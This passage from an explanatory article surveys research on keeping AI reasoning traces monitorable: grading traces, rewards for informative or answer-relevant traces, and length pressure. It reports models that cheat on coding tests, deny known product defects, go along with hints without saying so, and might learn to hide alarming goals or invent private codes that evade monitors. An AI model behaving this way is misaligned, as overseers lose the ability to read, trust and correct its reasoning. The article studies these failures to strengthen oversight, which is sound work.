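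Redwood Research accepts that this rules out a large and obvious effect. The reviewer estimates that the investigation removes about 80 per cent of the extra worry the news would have caused about deploying these models.

A small effect is harder to rule out. Graders with access to the trace disagreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without it disagreed when their instructions differed slightly. If the difference in instructions alone produces 3 per cent disagreement, the comparison can't detect a 1 per cent change caused by the trace, which might still matter in a very long training run.

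The monitorability score could also miss a rare but important change. Suppose that in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, the trace mentioned a goal that the developers would find alarming, and the grader marked down only those attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its traces remained just as informative about everything else. Since 1.5 per cent of all attempts were affected, this would involve 15 attempts in a million. The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error. If the training run covered ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, those attempts would still contain about 150 million tokens.

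The reviewer estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that trace grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking or other concerning things. Even if it did, the trace would probably still reveal any attempt by the model to do something harmful. But the suppression would hide earlier evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit the problem.

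OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded traces. All but one had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the trace sounded. But other properties may change faster, and the experiments did not test whether a model stops making rare admissions. This could be tested by training a model that occasionally makes such admissions, grading a small share of its traces and counting how many admissions remain.

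Some of OpenAI's reasons rest on evidence it has not published, so how reassuring the case is depends on how much one trusts the company. The reviewer would not be convinced if he assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively. That assumption sets a demanding standard, but an outside regulator might have to use it.

### The case for rewarding informative traces

Leaving traces ungraded may not be the safest policy if they can become less informative anyway. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that developers should train for monitorability directly. Ordinary training shapes a trace to help produce a good answer but does nothing to preserve details that only a monitor needs, so in their view a developer who wants those details has to reward them.

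Their method, published in October, doesn't ask whether a trace looks good. It rewards a trace for making the model's own output easier to predict. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt, and the reward for each pair is

reward = [log *P*(output given its own trace) − log(average *P*(output) over all the traces)] / length of output

Suppose a one-word answer has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four traces make the answer equally likely, the reward is zero, so a vague trace that could precede any answer gets no reward.

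Two further rules are meant to prevent abuse. The first caps the reward for traces that are already informative, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. The second penalizes the model if it starts giving different outputs after the same trace, which discourages it from inventing a private code in which ordinary words have new meanings. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn from it what a particular monitor looks for.

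Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose earlier training had made their traces less useful. These included a coding model that often cheated on its tests and a customer-support model that denied known product defects.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: attempts that solved the problem | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Coding: cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
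| Coding: other attempts wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer support: denied a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support: denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The coding model's undetected cheating fell from about 85 to about 17 in every 100 attempts. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less, because the training moved it towards traces that led to correct programs. Longer traces don't explain the better detection. When the researchers rewarded length alone until the traces were equally long, the monitor caught only 3.9 per cent of the cheating. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught more cheating but wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the other attempts, and the model solved far fewer problems.

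The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately spoiled. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor read part of a trace and predicted whether the final response would be safe. The method raised the monitor's balanced accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points.

A model could make its output easy to predict by copying the answer into the trace without explaining it. Anwar and colleagues removed the copied answers they detected and found that monitorability hardly changed. But a trace can also show what the model will do without giving the real reason. On the harmful requests, the traces became better predictors of the responses but had no more measurable influence on them than before. In a separate test of ethical judgments, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose only from 15 to 18 per cent, well within the margin of error.

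These results make a good case for more research, but not yet for using the method on a leading model. Anwar and colleagues say that further work must establish whether the gains persist under continued training and deliberate evasion. They also accept that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its traces. In response to the decline in Astra, OpenAI says it is working on measures that include training to encourage monitorability and methods that monitor a model's internal activity instead of its trace.

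### Rewarding traces that bear on the answer

A reasoning trace that doesn't affect the answer is a poor guide to how the model reached it. Some researchers therefore reward traces for affecting the answer, which they measure by damaging the trace and seeing how the answer changes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *CRoS* that the kind of damage matters a lot.

Two existing rewards test a trace by cutting off part of it. Early Answering checks whether the final answer changes, and Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Both can reward a bad trace, because a model whose trace contains very little useful information is close to guessing, so its answer may change whichever part is missing.

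CRoS instead keeps every step but shuffles the order. Its score is the log probability of the original answer after the original trace, minus its average log probability after shuffled versions. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the original and 0.3 and 0.2 after two shuffled versions, the score is 1.30. A trace of loosely connected remarks scores about zero because their order doesn't matter. Only right answers can receive the bonus, and the algorithm ranks them against one another.

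Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. All the trained models in the table also received the ordinary reward for right answers.

| Extra reward | Accuracy on new puzzles | Informative steps | Average length of trace (tokens) | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 52% | 1,890 | 18.8% |
| Early Answering | 34.2% | 41% | 350 | 4.8% |
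| CIR | 34.2% | 31% | 316 | 10.7% |
| CRoS | 46.8% | 54% | 1,762 | 34.0% |

The two rewards based on cutting the trace left the model's accuracy below the 37.0 per cent it scored before training. CRoS scored five points higher than rewarding answers alone, or 25 more right answers out of 500. On new examples of the two puzzles used in training, CRoS and rewarding answers alone tied at 34.5 per cent. The harm from the first two rewards is therefore clearer than the modest gain from CRoS.

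The last column of the table measures faithfulness. The researchers added a hint to each question, such as a professor's supposed answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. CRoS nearly doubled the share of traces that acknowledged the hint, though two thirds still did not.

It also made the model easier to sway. Its sycophancy score, which measures how far it goes along with such hints, rose to 0.218, compared with 0.139 for the model rewarded only for answers. If this score is the share of answers that hints changed, the share that hints changed without the model acknowledging them rose slightly, from roughly 11 to 14 per cent. The model trained with CRoS was also less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its trace also carries more of the trace's mistakes into its answer.

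Shuffling can also underrate sound solutions. A sound solution that checks four separate cases can take them in any order, so CRoS may give it a low score. A developer using this reward would need to make sure it doesn't discourage such solutions.

### Pressure for shorter traces

Developers often reward short traces because long ones use more compute. That reward influences how the model writes its trace, even if no grader reads it.

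Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained each of their three models separately with three methods of shortening traces. ThinkPrune cuts off any attempt that exceeds a fixed limit, L1 gives the model a target length in the prompt, and the third method rewards an attempt for being shorter than others at the same problem. They tested the faithfulness of each L1 model at three target lengths and of every other model at one setting, for a total of 15 settings.

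Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15. In one of the worst results, a model's traces became about 70 per cent shorter and its score fell from 38 to 21 per cent. But ThinkPrune shortened another model's traces by 42 per cent without reducing faithfulness, and the third method shortened that model's traces by 65 per cent while raising its score from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent.

Faithfulness fell mostly because answers became less consistent, not because explanations were missing. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60 per cent of the time, nobody can predict its answer more than 60 per cent of the time, however good its trace is. In the diabetes task, one model originally answered yes for every patient whose glucose level was in the diabetic range. After training, it answered yes in 91 per cent of attempts for those patients and in about half for patients with slightly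 raised glucose, while its traces still gave glucose as the main risk. Its faithfulness score fell from 77 to 12 per cent. Across all 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency and 0.46 with changes in length.

The traces mostly remained monitorable even when they became much shorter. The models still acknowledged that a user's views or a colleague's opinion had influenced them, which may take only a sentence. But monitorability did fall when training shortened the traces drastically.

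Anwar and colleagues used a different test, in which an AI judge scored from 0 to 4 how completely and clearly a trace explained the output. When they shortened the traces of a model with 120 billion parameters, its average score on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Their reward for informative traces recovered 56 per cent of that loss and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in length. A developer who wants shorter traces should therefore test how consistent the answers are as well as what the traces contain, and avoid extreme compression.

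### Getting more from a trace without rewarding it

Developers can also learn more from traces without special training. OpenAI asked a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new trace as well. This improved detection, especially when the first trace was short. Giving the monitor only the model's reply helped less. The results are preliminary, but developers can use this method on just the answers that seem suspicious.

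Another option is to run a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI found that this model could nearly match a larger model that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, although it used more compute. OpenAI trained each model only once, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

A developer who wants better arguments can have the model write a solution after its reasoning trace and reward only the solution. This doesn't fully protect the trace from the effects of training. Redwood Research suspects that some models don't distinguish sharply between the trace and the solution, and that rewarding the solution therefore also changes the reasoning in the trace. The developer can check for this by measuring the trace's monitorability before and after training, using tests that don't affect the reward.

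A developer can reasonably experiment with rewards like CRoS on a small model that only solves maths problems, because there is little misbehaviour for a monitor to find. If an agent can change a company's software or send its money, a few points of accuracy don't justify making its trace less informative. The safety argument for process supervision also supports grading the actions such an agent proposes, which an overseer can examine before the agent takes them.
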